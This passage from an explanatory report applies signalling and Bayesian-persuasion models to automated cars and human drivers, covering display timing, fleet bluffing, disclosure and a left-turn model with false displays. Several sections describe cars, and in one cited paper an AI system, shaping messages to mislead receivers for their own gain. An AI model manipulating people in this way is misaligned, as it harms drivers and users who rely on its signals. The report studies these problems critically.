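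### Too early

An earlier message leaves more time for something to overturn the plan. Let *c* be the chance that the car reverses its plan after the driver has acted on the message. A driver who turns in response to "yielding" gets 3 if the car yields and −10 if it goes, or 3 − 13*c* on average. A driver who waits in response to "going" gets 1 if the car goes and 0 if it stops, or 1 − *c* on average.

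Each percentage point of reversals lowers the driver's expected payoff by 0.13 after a "yielding" message but by only 0.01 after a "going" message. A car whose plan is still uncertain should therefore be much slower to announce that it will yield than that it will go. If cars reversed more than 3/14 of their "yielding" messages, drivers should wait despite the message.

The driving-simulator experiment in *The Matter of How and When* (Rettenmaier and Bengler, 2021) had 31 participants and included a case where an automated car signalled that it would yield and then drove on. The car and the participant approached a narrow stretch of road from opposite ends, and the law required the car to yield because the obstruction was on its side. At 50 metres from the bottleneck, the car displayed a green arrow and moved towards the edge of the road to give way. At 30 metres, it lost track of the participant's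 vehicle, switched to an orange arrow, moved back and drove on. All the participants said they noticed the change, and in theory they had time to stop, but 48% of them crashed.

In two earlier studies, where the car communicated by display alone or by movement alone, similar reversals led to crashes in 95% and 97% of cases. Rettenmaier and Bengler attribute the improvement to the display of the changed plan, though they are comparing separate groups of people. The simulated car also did not react to what the driver did after it communicated, so these percentages are a poor guide to crash rates on real roads. They do show that a correction may not undo the effect of an early message, even when people see it.

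### Too late

Rettenmaier and Bengler calculated the latest moment at which a message is still useful by adding up the time a driver needs to respond: 100 milliseconds to detect the signal, 35 to look at it, about 600 to decide and 600 to move a foot to the pedal, for a total of 1,338 milliseconds. In the simulator, the car communicated that long before the driver would reach the last point where gentle braking, at 2 metres per second squared, would still be enough. Decision and response times measured in encounters where the car yielded gave almost the same total, 1,298 milliseconds.

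A driver travelling at 30 km/h covers about 11 metres in that time and needs another 17 metres to stop at the same gentle rate, so the message has to arrive at least 28 metres before the stopping point. At 50 km/h, the distance is about 67 metres. A display that always lights up at 40 metres would give the slower driver ample time but would be too late for the faster one.

A display cannot rely on physics alone. If both vehicles approach at 30 km/h from the same distance, the automated car also needs 17 metres to stop gently. The driver must therefore receive the message about 1.3 seconds before the car reaches the point where it can no longer comfortably change its plan. Until then, the driver has to trust the software to keep to it.

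Even this timing was too late for many participants, who braked before the car communicated in 122 of 248 passages (49%). In 69 of those, they braked so early, on average more than four seconds beforehand, that they never triggered the timed message and the simulator fell back on a fixed distance. Rettenmaier and Bengler recommend communicating earlier to avoid this unnecessary braking, but their experiment did not compare earlier and later messages, so it cannot show how much time an earlier one would save.

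*External Human–Machine Interfaces Can Be Misleading* cites an earlier finding that pedestrians were willing to cross sooner when a car's display lit up one second before the car began to slow than when there was no display. A display that lit up one second after braking began helped less. This makes sense, because the early display tells pedestrians something they cannot yet see, but that also leaves them with nothing to check it against.

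In a virtual-reality experiment, *eHMI for All* (2026) found that human drivers entered an intersection after 13.8 seconds on average when the automated vehicle had a display, and 15.1 seconds when it did not. This result favours having a display but doesn't show when best to light it.

A radio message to a screen in the driver's own car could arrive before an external display is legible. Li, Liu and Deml, in *HMI-based Communication Methods for Negotiation*, showed 50 people videos of each kind of display alone and of both together. Participants rated the in-car display as more effective than the external display or the combination, but seven other ratings, including trust and safety, showed no significant difference. Nobody had to drive, so the survey did not test whether an earlier radio message would change what drivers do.

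### Binding a whole fleet to a rule

A manufacturer may be unable to commit its cars to going at a junction but able to commit them to a rule about what they display. It would choose and publish the rule in advance, and each car would apply it at every junction. Bayesian persuasion assumes this kind of commitment.

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) introduces its model with a prosecutor who wants a judge to convict. Of every 100 defendants, 30 are guilty. The judge wants to reach the correct verdict and, without further evidence, would acquit them all. The prosecutor chooses how to investigate and must report the result truthfully. The investigation that wins him the most convictions returns "guilty" for all 30 guilty defendants and for 30 of the 70 innocent ones. A defendant with that result is equally likely to be guilty or innocent. The model assumes that the judge convicts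 when the odds are even, so she convicts 60 defendants, although she knows that only 30 are guilty and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to secure convictions.

The judge gains nothing from this investigation. She would reach 70 correct verdicts by acquitting everyone. She also reaches 70 with the prosecutor's evidence, because all 40 acquittals and 30 of the 60 convictions are correct. A fully informative investigation would have given her 100 correct verdicts.

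The same calculation applies to a fleet of 1,000 cars, where 50 are committed and cannot stop and 950 are flexible. Without a binding rule, every car displays "I am going". Only 5% are committed, which is below the 2/13 threshold, so the driver always turns. The driver's average payoff is 0.05 × (−10) + 0.95 × 3 = 2.35, and the fleet's is 0.05 × (−10) + 0.95 × 1 = 0.45.

Suppose the fleet can now choose a binding rule. It does best when as many drivers as possible wait, and drivers will wait if at least 2/13 of the cars displaying "I am going" are committed. With 50 committed cars, up to 325 cars can display that message, because 50 ÷ 325 = 2/13. The rule therefore has all 50 committed cars and 275 of the flexible ones (about 29%) display "I am going", while the other 675 display "I can stop". The driver waits for the 325 and turns in front of the 675. The fleet averages 0.325 × 3 + 0.675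 × 1 = 1.65, and the driver averages 0.325 × 1 + 0.675 × 3 = 2.35.

Under an honest rule, only the 50 committed cars display "I am going". The fleet then averages 0.05 × 3 + 0.95 × 1 = 1.10, and the driver averages 0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 3 = 2.90.

| | Cars showing "I am going" | Collisions | Fleet's average | Driver's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No binding rule | 1,000 | 50 | 0.45 | 2.35 |
| Fleet's best rule | 325 | 0 | 1.65 | 2.35 |
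| Honest rule | 50 | 0 | 1.10 | 2.90 |

Either binding rule raises the combined payoff from 2.80 to 4.00, because drivers stop turning in front of cars that can't brake. The fleet gets all of the extra 1.20 under its best rule, but only 0.65 under the honest rule, with the other 0.55 going to the driver. Each flexible car that bluffs successfully transfers 2 from the driver to the fleet, so the driver gains only to the extent that the rule allows less bluffing than the fleet's best rule does.

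The driver gains nothing from the display under the fleet's best rule, because "I am going" leaves them indifferent between waiting and turning. They would do equally well if they ignored it, with more crashes but fewer needless waits. A regulator who counted only collisions would see no difference between the fleet's best rule and the honest one.

Kamenica and Gentzkow's general method confirms that the fleet cannot do better than 1.65. Bayes' rule requires the receiver's beliefs, averaged over all the messages, to equal the prior, and the sender can produce any set of beliefs that meets this condition. Here the belief is 0 after "I can stop" and 2/13 after "I am going", and 0.675 × 0 + 0.325 × 2/13 = 0.05, which is the prior. The fleet's payoff is 1 at the first belief and 3 at the second. A straight line between these two points passes through 1.65 at the prior, and no other pair of beliefs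 gives a higher value there. Kamenica and Gentzkow also prove that a sender with this power does at least as well as in any other communication game, so the fleet cannot get more than 1.65 from messages alone.

The fleet's best rule leaves the driver exactly indifferent about whether to wait, so the result depends on how the driver breaks the tie. Kazıklı and colleagues assume that an indifferent receiver does what the sender prefers. They defend this assumption by noting that the sender could alter its rule slightly. If 274 flexible cars bluffed instead of 275, waiting would be strictly better for the driver, and the fleet would lose almost nothing.

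The size of the crash penalty matters much more. If each side loses 100 in a crash, 5% is well above the threshold of 2/103, and the driver waits for every car even without a binding rule. The fleet then gets 3 and the driver gets 1. An honest rule would still raise the driver's payoff to 2.90 but reduce the fleet's to 1.10. A manufacturer might volunteer for an honest rule under the smaller penalty, because it would do better than with no rule, but would have to be forced to accept one under the larger, more realistic penalty.

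*Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees* (2026) studies the same problem with an AI system as the sender and its human user as the receiver. The system observes a string of bits, and the user scores a point for each bit guessed correctly. The paper derives bounds on how much of that score the user can keep when the system chooses the message rule that best serves its own objective. These bounds depend only on how well the user would do with no message. At the junction, the driver's expected payoff with no message is 2.35, and the driver gets exactly that under the fleet's best rule. A receiver who knows the rule can always ignore the messages, so persuasion cannot push the expected payoff below the no-message level. A driver who mistook the fleet's best rule for the honest one could get less.

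### Who could enforce an honest rule?

Kamenica and Gentzkow describe several settings in which a sender is bound. The law may require disclosure, contracts or reputation may hold an organisation to its procedures, or the receiver may observe the test directly, as when a software company offers a free trial. Medical journals require researchers to register a clinical trial before enrolling anyone, and a trial that departs from its registered design loses its validity.

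Reputation is unlikely to deter bluffing effectively at junctions. A driver who waits for a bluffing car sees it go, as it signalled it would, and never learns that it could have stopped, so the driver can't complain about the bluff.

Registration is more promising. A manufacturer could file its display software with a regulator, and auditors could compare the filed rule with the cars' logs. But the legal duty would need careful wording. Kamenica and Gentzkow's prosecutor must report his results truthfully, yet he still secures 30 wrongful convictions because he controls the investigation. Similarly, a law that only required cars to do what they display would permit bluffing, since each of the 275 bluffing cars does go once the driver waits. The law would have to forbid a car from displaying "I am going" when it could still stop. Auditors could use logs of speed, distance and brake condition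 to determine afterwards whether it could have stopped.

This kind of honest rule would also be easier to audit than a mixed one, because a single flexible car displaying "I am going" would violate it. Under the fleet's best rule, which is mixed, a flexible car may display any message, so auditors would need several hundred logged encounters to tell whether 29% or 35% of flexible cars were bluffing. The difference matters because at 35% the committed share falls to about 13%, below the threshold, and drivers should start turning in front of cars that can't stop.

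Enforceable payments could replace direct control over messages. *Sender-Receiver Games with Payment Commitments* (2026) proves that a sender who can privately randomise over binding promises of payment can reach the same best payoffs as in suitable versions of Bayesian persuasion. At the junction, a flexible car gains 2 by bluffing when drivers expect honesty, so a fine of more than 2 would remove the temptation if it were certain to be imposed. If auditors examined only one encounter in 50, the fine would have to exceed 100. Who wrote the contract would also matter, because a manufacturer free to choose the payments would choose ones that supported the rule best for itself.

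No enforcement is perfect, and the theory suggests that senders can tolerate this better than receivers can. Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin (2024) show that when a sender's equilibrium payoff is unique, it is robust to imperfect commitment. In the fleet example, up to 275 flexible cars could ignore the rule and always bluff without lowering the fleet's payoff, because the fleet could have all the others admit that they can stop. But every car that escapes an honest rule lowers the drivers' average payoff, which is back to 2.35 once 275 have escaped.

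## When does it pay to say nothing, and what does silence tell the human?

An honest display rule needs an enforcer because any car can show any message. If cars could prove their claims, drivers wouldn't need the enforcer, and they could also draw conclusions about a car that offered no proof. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed in 1981 that when proof takes no money or effort and everyone knows the sender has it, such conclusions lead even a sender who would rather keep quiet to reveal everything. Economists call this "unravelling".

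### Three vans and a certificate

Suppose a road carries equal numbers of three kinds of automated van, which look alike but need 80, 40 or 30 metres to stop, depending on load and brakes. Each van has an inspector's certificate of its stopping distance, which it can send by radio to an oncoming driver who wants to turn. It can withhold the certificate but cannot forge one. The driver leaves as much room as they expect the van to need, and every van benefits from extra room because it has less need to slow down.

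1. If all the vans stay silent, the driver expects a stopping distance of 50 metres, the average of the three, and leaves that much room. An 80-metre van does better by sending its certificate, because it then gets 80.
2. Once the 80-metre vans do this, a silent van must be one of the other two kinds, so the driver leaves only 35 metres. A 40-metre van preferred silence when silence was worth 50 metres, but now it gains 5 metres by sending its certificate.
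3. The only silent vans left are those that need 30 metres, and the driver leaves them 30.

The same steps would break up any group of silent senders, because the member with the most favourable information is always above the group's average and so has a reason to disclose it. In the end, the human can infer from silence that the sender is the type whose information is least favourable to it, which here is the van with the best brakes. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Silence is Safest* (2018) makes the same argument for companies, where the firm with the best news discloses first, then the firm with the next best, and so on.

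At the junction, proof could replace a binding rule. The earlier fleet has 50 committed cars, which cannot stop, and 950 flexible ones, which can. If a committed car could prove that it cannot stop, it would, because drivers would otherwise turn into its path. Drivers would then know that every silent car was flexible. The payoffs would match those of the binding honest rule, 1.10 for the fleet and 2.90 for the driver.

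This depends on proof changing what the driver does. If each side loses 100 in a crash, drivers already wait for every silent car in this fleet. A committed car then gains nothing by proving that it is committed, so it may stay silent.

The argument also applies more readily to abilities than to plans, which an inspector cannot certify in advance.

### What stops the unravelling

The simplest obstacle is that sending a certificate may be a burden. Suppose it is as bad for a van as losing 15 metres of room. An 80-metre van still sends it, because 80 − 15 = 65 is better than 50. A 40-metre van would be left with 25, which is less than the 30 it would get even if drivers assumed the worst about it, so it stays silent. Drivers then leave 35 metres for every silent van, which is 5 metres too little for half of them.

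A receiver may also doubt whether the sender has anything to disclose, an explanation for silence associated with a 1985 paper by Ronald Dye. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* describes a seller whose product test is occasionally inconclusive. A seller who knows the product is good says so, while one who knows it is bad stays silent. The buyer can't distinguish this silence from that of a seller with no result, and so somewhat overvalues the bad product.

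This can matter for safety. Suppose that half of each kind of van has no radio. Out of 600 vans, only the hundred 80-metre vans with radios send certificates. The other 500 need 44 metres on average, so drivers leave each of them 44 metres. A 40-metre van with a radio therefore gets more room by staying silent. The hundred 80-metre vans without radios also get 44 metres, little more than half of what they need. If fewer than a quarter of the vans lacked radios, the 40-metre vans with radios would send certificates too, but the 30-metre vans would still get more room by staying silent, because drivers couldn't tell them apart from the vans without radios.

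Receivers may also fail to work out what silence implies. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested this with a simple game in which senders could disclose or withhold private information. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. How much they withheld depended strongly on how they expected receivers to react, and those expectations were accurate on average. Many receivers were not sceptical enough about silence unless they got repeated feedback.

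Suppose some drivers make this mistake with the vans and leave a silent one 50 metres, as if it were average. If more than half do so, a 40-metre van gets more than 40 metres on average by staying silent, whatever the other drivers conclude. The mistaken drivers lose only a little time, because the silent vans can stop sooner than the drivers assume. If silence instead hid a failed sensor, the same mistake could injure them.

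Experience may not correct it either, since a driver who leaves 50 metres for a van that needs 30 never learns that 30 would have been enough. A column on VoxEU concludes that policymakers should help customers understand "the sound of silence".

All these examples assume the sender knows which belief it wants the receiver to hold. *Silence is Safest* takes its title from the case where the sender is unsure of the receiver's preferences. If a van can't predict whether a driver who learns its stopping distance will leave more room or hurry across in front of it, no type has a clear reason to disclose first.

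### When the power to disclose does harm

Unravelling helps the receiver, who learns everything, but it can hurt the sender badly. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (Mattsson, Berker and colleagues, 2026) shows that an AI system that knows the facts and whose only goal is to help someone can leave that person worse off than if the system did not exist.

In their example, a defender is equally likely to be strong or weak. An attacker cannot tell which and chooses a major attack, a minor attack or none. The defender's payoff comes first in each cell.

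| Attacker's choice | If the defender is strong | If the defender is weak |
|---|---|---|
| **Launch a major attack** | 0, −2 | −10, 3 |
| **Launch a minor attack** | 2, 1 | 2, 2 |
| **Hold back** | 3, 2 | 3, 0 |

Without the AI, the attacker expects 0.5 from a major attack, 1.5 from a minor one and 1 from holding back. So it launches the minor attack, and the defender gets 2 whether strong or weak.

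Now suppose an AI learns the defender's strength and then decides whether to prove it publicly. When the defender is strong, the AI proves it, because the attacker then holds back and the defender gets 3 instead of 2. The attacker knows this, so it takes silence to mean weakness and launches a major attack. A weak defender gets −10 whether the AI stays silent or admits the weakness. The defender's average payoff therefore falls from 2 to (3 − 10)/2 = −3.5.

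The AI never makes a mistake and never acts against the defender's interests. Each disclosure helps a strong defender, but because disclosure is possible, weak defenders lose the protection they had when the attacker could not tell them from strong ones. If the AI could commit in advance to uninformative messages, the attacker would learn nothing from its silence and the defender would get 2 again. The attacker would have to know about that commitment and believe it, so a promise that the AI could break whenever the defender turned out to be strong would not be enough.

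With the same payoffs, the AI does damage only if the chance that the defender is strong lies between 1/4 and 2/3. Below 1/4, the attacker would launch a major attack on a defender of unknown strength anyway, so the AI helps by sparing strong defenders that attack. Above 2/3, the attacker would leave a defender of unknown strength alone, so a strong defender gains nothing from disclosure and the AI can stay silent without harm. Mattsson and colleagues prove only that games of this kind exist and do not estimate how often real conflicts resemble them.

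Making the disclosure private does not remove the problem. In a second example, the defender can guess which of two equally likely states holds, or decline to guess. The defender loses 10 for a wrong guess, so an uninformed defender declines, and the attacker's best reply leaves the defender with 3. If an AI privately tells the defender the state, the defender guesses correctly. The attacker never sees the message but knows that the AI will send it, and switches to a move that leaves the defender with 2. The defender is still better off listening to the AI, because declining would now leave it with only 1.

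Partial silence can also work in the defender's favour. Mattsson and colleagues describe a contest with four equally likely states. Once the state is public, the defender is certain to win in two of them and the attacker in the other two. If the AI always announces the state, the defender wins half the time, which is no better than having no AI. If it announces only the two favourable states, the defender wins three-quarters of the time. When the AI is silent, the attacker can infer that the state is one of the two that favour it, but not which one, so it doesn't know which move would win. The AI has no reason to break this silence, since naming either state would guarantee the defender's defeat. In the game with strong and weak defenders, by contrast, silence could not last because the strong type gained by revealing itself.

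### How a missing warning can reassure

Silence can also change behaviour when nobody is hiding anything. *Adverse Effects of V2V Adoption on Road Safety* (Liu, Brown and Paarporn, 2026) models vehicle-to-vehicle (V2V) communication, in which equipped cars receive warnings by radio. The warnings are about accidents that have already happened, not what another vehicle intends to do. The model is still relevant to displays because drivers respond to the absence of a warning as well as to a warning.

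Each driver chooses to drive carefully or recklessly. Careful driving costs 1 if no accident occurs, because the care was wasted, and reckless driving costs *r* if one does. If *P* is the probability of an accident, careful driving costs 1 − *P* on average and reckless driving costs *rP*. A driver without the equipment is therefore reckless as long as *P* is below

1 ÷ (1 + *r*)

which is 23.0% when *r* is 3.35, the value in the paper's worked example.

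An equipped driver has more information. Let *q* be the probability that the system detects an accident and β the probability that it then shows a warning. There are no false alarms, so a driver who sees a warning always becomes careful. A driver who sees none has some evidence that the road is clear, and stays reckless up to a higher accident probability:

1 ÷ (1 + *r*(1 − β*q*))

In the example, β is 0.35 and the system detects about 64% of accidents when half of drivers have the equipment. Warnings then cover about 22% of accidents, and the threshold rises to about 27.7%.

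Bayes' rule explains the difference. At the higher threshold, accidents occur on about 2,775 of every 10,000 occasions, and equipped drivers receive warnings on 618 of them. They get no warning on the other 9,382 occasions, and accidents occur on 2,157 of those, or 23.0%. An equipped driver who gets no warning therefore faces the same risk as an unequipped driver at the lower threshold, and acts the same way. The driver is right to be reassured by the silence, but it makes them more willing to be reckless on a road that is more dangerous overall.

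Recklessness in turn causes accidents, so the model has to find a level of risk that is consistent with the behaviour it produces. Liu, Brown and Paarporn prove two theorems about that level:

- With a fixed signalling probability, there are cases in which the equilibrium probability of an accident rises as more drivers adopt the equipment.
- If the system's designer chooses the best signalling probability at each level of adoption, the equilibrium probability of an accident never rises with adoption.

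The accident probability rises only slightly in the example. It is still 23.0% when half of drivers have the equipment, because some unequipped drivers become careful and offset the recklessness of the equipped ones. Once adoption reaches about 94%, too few unequipped drivers remain to do this, and the probability starts to climb, reaching 23.5% when everyone has the equipment.

The best policy is to show either every detected accident or none. As the designer raises β from zero, the accident probability may first rise, because silence becomes more reassuring, and then fall, because more drivers get warnings, so its lowest point is always at one end of the range. The designer should show every detected accident if doing so brings the accident probability below 1 ÷ (1 + *r*), and otherwise show none. In the example, that means giving no warnings until about 79% of drivers have the equipment,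 and every possible warning after that. At full adoption, showing every detected accident gives an accident probability of 21.2%, compared with 23.0% for showing none and 23.5% for showing 35% of them.

The model depends heavily on its assumption that drivers respond to any gain in safety by driving more recklessly. It implies that warnings don't help if accidents are costly enough. With the example's risk function, no warning policy reduces accidents once *r* reaches 3.8, even if the system detects every accident, because drivers are already so careful that warnings mostly lead them to take less care. Liu, Brown and Paarporn do not test this against observed driving. Their paper corrects an equation in a 2022 model by Gould and Brown, who had already found that warning only equipped drivers could cause more accidents than warning nobody.

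### A display that stays dark on purpose

Most prototype displays light up at a set distance, whether or not the other person needs the information. *External Human-Machine Interface based on Intent Recognition* (Sun, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tested a display that lights up only when the software detects a conflict between the car's plan and a pedestrian's.

To train the software, they used 275 encounters between pedestrians and vehicles that drones had filmed at German junctions. From the positions and speeds of both sides, it learned to classify who would go first, with about 95% accuracy for pedestrians and 96% for vehicles. It turns each side's position relative to the learned boundary into a number between 0 and 1, *s*ₚ for the pedestrian and *s*ᵥ for the vehicle, and combines them into a cooperation score:

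*s*ᵥ(1 − *s*ₚ) + *s*ₚ(1 − *s*ᵥ)

The score is high when one side is going and the other is giving way. Values of 0.95 and 0.05, for example, give about 0.91, while two values of 0.95 give about 0.10. The display stays dark if the score is at least 0.9. It lights up if the score is lower and the two sides are either both hesitating or both pressing ahead.

In a virtual-reality experiment, 32 people each crossed a road six times in front of an automated car travelling at 7 metres per second. The car yielded in three crossings and drove through in the other three. In each set of three, the car had no display, an ordinary display that lit up at 25 metres, or the selective display. The displays showed "WALK" or "DON'T WALK", and the message was always true.

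| Average per crossing | No display | Ordinary display | Selective display |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Car yields:** length of encounter | 10.06 s | 8.77 s | 7.63 s |
| **Car yields:** looks at the car | 2.41 | 2.13 | 1.78 |
| **Car drives on:** time until pedestrian stops | 3.04 s | 2.96 s | 2.17 s |
| **Car drives on:** looks at the car | 1.55 | 2.00 | 1.67 |

When the car yielded, people with the selective display also spent 17% less time looking at it than people with the ordinary display. On the reported averages, the ordinary display shortened these encounters by 12.8% compared with no display, and the selective display shortened them by a further 13.0%. When the car drove on, pedestrians stopped about 27% sooner with the selective display than with the ordinary one. These averages do not support the summary by Sun and colleagues, which gives the efficiency gain as 12.8% when the car yielded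 and 13.0% when it did not. *TransCAVE-E* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2026) repeats the figures from that summary.

These results are weaker evidence about silence than they seem. When the car yielded, the selective display lit up in every trial, so its advantage must have come from its timing, not from staying dark. The display did stay dark when the car drove on, lighting up in only 17 of 32 trials. That is 47% fewer prompts than a display that always lights up, although the paper reports a 40% reduction.

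The effect on safety in those trials was mixed. Sun and colleagues measured the gap between when the pedestrian and a vehicle would reach the same point if neither changed speed. A larger gap is safer. For an oncoming human-driven car in the other lane, the gap averaged 3.25 seconds with the selective display and 2.86 seconds with the ordinary one. The ordinary display may have drawn attention away from that car. For the automated car, the gap was slightly smaller with the selective display, which Sun and colleagues attributed to its fewer prompts.

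The participants knew that the car might show no message, but they had little chance to learn the selective display's rule because each of them met it only twice, once when the car yielded and once when it drove on. Pedestrians who met such cars every day could come to read a dark display as confirmation that the car had understood them. They would then respond to it much as equipped drivers in the V2V model respond to a missing warning, and a car that had misjudged them or had a broken display would look the same as one that had judged them correctly.

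### What drivers learn from a missing turn signal

Drivers already make this choice when they use turn signals. Jokhio, Olleja and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring turn signal usage patterns in lane changes*, analysed 1,791 lane changes by 103 drivers on the motorway around Gothenburg. Drivers signalled before they began to move across in 59.9% of cases, after they had begun in 32.9%, and never in 7.2%. They therefore signalled in 92.8% of lane changes, but in about a third of all lane changes the signal came too late to give advance notice.

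Drivers were more likely to signal properly when another vehicle was nearby. They were less likely to signal late if a vehicle was close behind in their own lane. When a vehicle was immediately behind in the lane they were entering, the odds of not signalling, rather than signalling early, were about two-thirds lower, and each additional second of gap raised those odds by about 60%. Like the selective display, these drivers signalled less when there was less need, but they relied on their own judgement of who was nearby.

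The sample may not be typical. All the drivers drove instrumented Volvo test cars, and 11 professional test drivers made nearly 40% of the lane changes. Jokhio and colleagues cite an earlier study in Virginia in which drivers signalled in only 44% of lane changes. They also cite an American analysis of crashes and near-crashes in which drivers signalled in 85% of planned moves to the left but only 24% of sudden, unplanned ones made to avoid a vehicle ahead, when other drivers would most need a signal.

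A missing signal is therefore weak evidence that a driver will stay in lane. Suppose that one car in 20 is about to change lanes and that cars staying in lane never signal. At the Gothenburg rate, seeing no signal lowers the chance of a lane change from 5% to about 2%. If every driver signalled in advance, the chance would fall to zero. According to Jokhio and colleagues, Germany's transport ministry requires automated vehicles to signal three to five seconds before a lane change. A missing signal from a car that follows this rule is much better evidence than one from a car with a human driver, but other drivers can use the difference only if they can tell which cars are automated.

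## How does the left-turn model combine the three choices, and how were its payoffs estimated?

The left-turn examples so far have used invented payoffs and taken the agent's choices one at a time. Liu and colleagues combine all three choices in one model and estimate its payoffs from filmed traffic. They released the paper as a preprint in 2025, and *IEEE Transactions on Intelligent Transportation Systems* has since accepted it. The model yields specific recommendations about displays, but these depend on the payoffs, and the method used to estimate the payoffs from the film has several weak points.

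### Three stages and eight outcomes

As in the earlier left-turn game, the human driver can turn or yield, and the automated car can drive on or yield. The car also decides whether to disclose, then when, and then what. It leads if it discloses before the driver acts.

Before any of this, the car selects a target combination of moves, which Liu and colleagues call the "expected strategy". They use the combination with the highest total payoff for the two vehicles. The car then looks for a disclosure that will lead to that combination.

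Without a display, there are four possible outcomes. A display that can show either "going" or "yielding" doubles the number to eight:

| What the car shows and does | If the driver turns | If the driver yields |
|---|---|---|
| Shows "going" and goes (truthful) | Both press ahead | Car passes first |
| Shows "yielding" and yields (truthful) | Driver passes first | Both hold back |
| Shows "going" but yields (false) | Driver passes first | Both hold back |
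| Shows "yielding" but goes (false) | Both press ahead | Car passes first |

Each combination of moves therefore appears twice, once after a truthful display and once after a false one. In the model, a deception succeeds if the encounter ends in the combination the car was aiming for.

In the truthful half of the model, the driver is the follower and has already seen the car's move, so a truthful display tells the driver nothing new. But when Liu and colleagues add the display, they also change the straight-going car's objective from the best payoff for itself to the highest total payoff. A car with the second objective could give way to more drivers even without a display, so comparing the two versions mixes the effect of the display with the effect of the new objective.

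### A driver who believes every display

The car chooses its intention instead of having nature assign it, so the driver has no prior probability to start from. Liu and colleagues instead assume that the driver believes every display. A driver who sees "yielding" assumes that the car is slowing at the average rate of the vehicles that yielded in the traffic data.

The car chooses a display *s* and a move *m*. The driver replies with *b*(*s*), the best reply to a car that really makes move *s*, so the outcome is the pair *b*(*s*) and *m*. An honest car must choose *s* = *m* and has two options. A car that may deceive has four, including the two honest ones, so permission to deceive can raise the payoff that the car is trying to maximise or leave it unchanged, but can't reduce it. The model excludes any such reduction because its drivers go on believing the display however often cars lie.

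Perfect Bayesian equilibrium rules this out, because the driver's belief would have to reflect how often cars lie. If 30 of every 100 cars showing "yielding" drove on, the driver should expect a 30% chance that the car will drive on. This is above the threshold of 3/14 in the game with invented payoffs, so drivers there would stop turning. The driver in this model would still put the chance at zero and turn. The solution is therefore a leader-follower solution with a credulous follower, and it can be a perfect Bayesian equilibrium only if the car never gains from a false display. Unlike Crawford's model of lying, which had believers and sceptics in the same population, this model has only believers.

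Liu and colleagues acknowledge the assumption and leave the effects of widespread deception on trust to future research. In *Aligning with Human Values to Enhance Interaction*, Peng and Liu (2025) later used a Bayesian inference model to study displays in lane changes.

### Payoffs made from acceleration

Every payoff in the left-turn model is the sum of a constant, one or two weighted accelerations, and a random error. Acceleration stands for both comfort and risk. Liu and colleagues leave out direct measures of how close the vehicles came to colliding because, they argue, danger shows up in how hard people brake or accelerate.

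The newer left-turn model adds the disclosure stages, but much of the rest was already in use. *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Vehicle Unprotected Left Turns Considering Drivers' Bounded Rationality* (Lian, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes two earlier left-turn games by Rahmati and co-authors, one with simultaneous moves and one with a leader. Each vehicle had two actions, and each payoff included an error term. The leader-follower version also built its payoffs from a constant and two accelerations, according to *Recognizing Intentions of Conflicting Vehicles and Analyzing of Intention Consistency* (Zhou, Hang and Sun, 2025).

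The first of the two accelerations, *a*, is the vehicle's own acceleration at the start of the encounter. The second, *c*, is the highest acceleration that keeps the vehicle out of the conflict zone, where the two paths cross, until the other vehicle has left it. A negative *c* means the vehicle has to brake. A vehicle's payoff includes *c* only when the other vehicle intends to go.

Suppose that the driver is 20 metres from the conflict zone, travelling at 6 metres per second, and has to cover 30 metres to clear it. The car is 30 metres away, travelling at 10 metres per second, and has to cover 40 metres. Neither is accelerating, so the driver would clear the zone in 5 seconds and the car in 4. A vehicle at distance *d* and speed *v* covers *vt* + ½*ct*² in time *t*. Setting this equal to *d*, with *t* as the other vehicle's clearing time, gives

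*c* = 2(*d* − *vt*) ÷ *t*²

For the driver, *c* is 2(20 − 24) ÷ 16 = −0.5 metres per second squared, and for the car it is 2(30 − 50) ÷ 25 = −1.6. To let the other vehicle go first, the driver would therefore have to brake gently and the car would have to brake harder.

Liu and colleagues estimated the following payoffs, in which *a* and *c* belong to the vehicle named at the top of the column:

| Intentions | Left-turning driver's payoff | Straight-going vehicle's payoff |
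|---|---|---|
| **Driver turns, car goes** | 0.954 + 5.107*a* + 1.273*c* | 1.277 + 3.276*a* + 1.505*c* |
| **Driver turns, car yields** | 2.440 + 2.950*a* | 2.723 + 0.724*a* + 2.495*c* |
| **Driver yields, car goes** | 3.359 + 1.174*a* + 4.748*c* | 3.435 + 2.969*a* |
| **Driver yields, car yields** | 1.245 − 1.232*a* | 0.565 + 1.030*a* |

In the example, *a* is zero for both vehicles. If the car goes, the driver gets 0.985 by yielding and 0.318 by turning, so the driver yields. If the car yields, the driver gets 2.440 by turning and 1.245 by yielding, so the driver turns. A car that moves first therefore goes, because it gets 3.435 by going and −1.269 by yielding.

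The estimated payoffs include nothing like the crash penalty of 10 in the invented game. If the driver turns, the car in this example gets −1.131 by going and −1.269 by yielding, so it slightly prefers to go. "Driver turns, car goes" describes what the two sides intended at the start, but in the film one of them then gave way. The estimates reflect how drivers felt about a contest that ended safely, so they can't be used to weigh a delay against a collision.

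### From payoffs to predictions

The error term covers whatever influences drivers but doesn't show on film, such as being late for work. It makes the predictions probabilistic. Under the logit rule that Liu and colleagues use, the chance that an option with measured payoff *x* is really better than one with measured payoff *y* is

*e*ˣ ÷ (*e*ˣ + *e*ʸ)

Two equal payoffs give 50%. A difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%.

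In the example, the driver prefers yielding to a car that goes with probability 0.661, and prefers turning in front of a car that yields with probability 0.768. For "driver yields, car goes" to be the solution when the car leads, the driver must prefer yielding to a car that goes, and the car must prefer this outcome to what would follow if it yielded. What would follow is either a turn by the driver, which the car likes less with probability 0.991, or a stand-off, which it likes less with probability 0.946. The probability of the outcome is therefore

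0.661 × (0.768 × 0.991 + 0.232 × 0.946) = 0.648

The same method gives 15% for both pressing ahead, 13% for the driver passing first and 7% for a stand-off.

Maximum likelihood estimation reverses this calculation, working from the observed outcomes back to the coefficients. An encounter like this one contributes a factor of 0.648 to the likelihood if the driver yielded and the car went, or 0.151 if both pressed ahead. Liu and colleagues multiply the factors from all the encounters and look for the 20 coefficients that maximize the product.

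The method treats only the observer as uncertain. It assumes that the players know each other's payoffs, including the parts the camera misses, and never choose badly. Lian and colleagues' own left-turn model instead allows for drivers' errors.

### A mismatch in the printed equations

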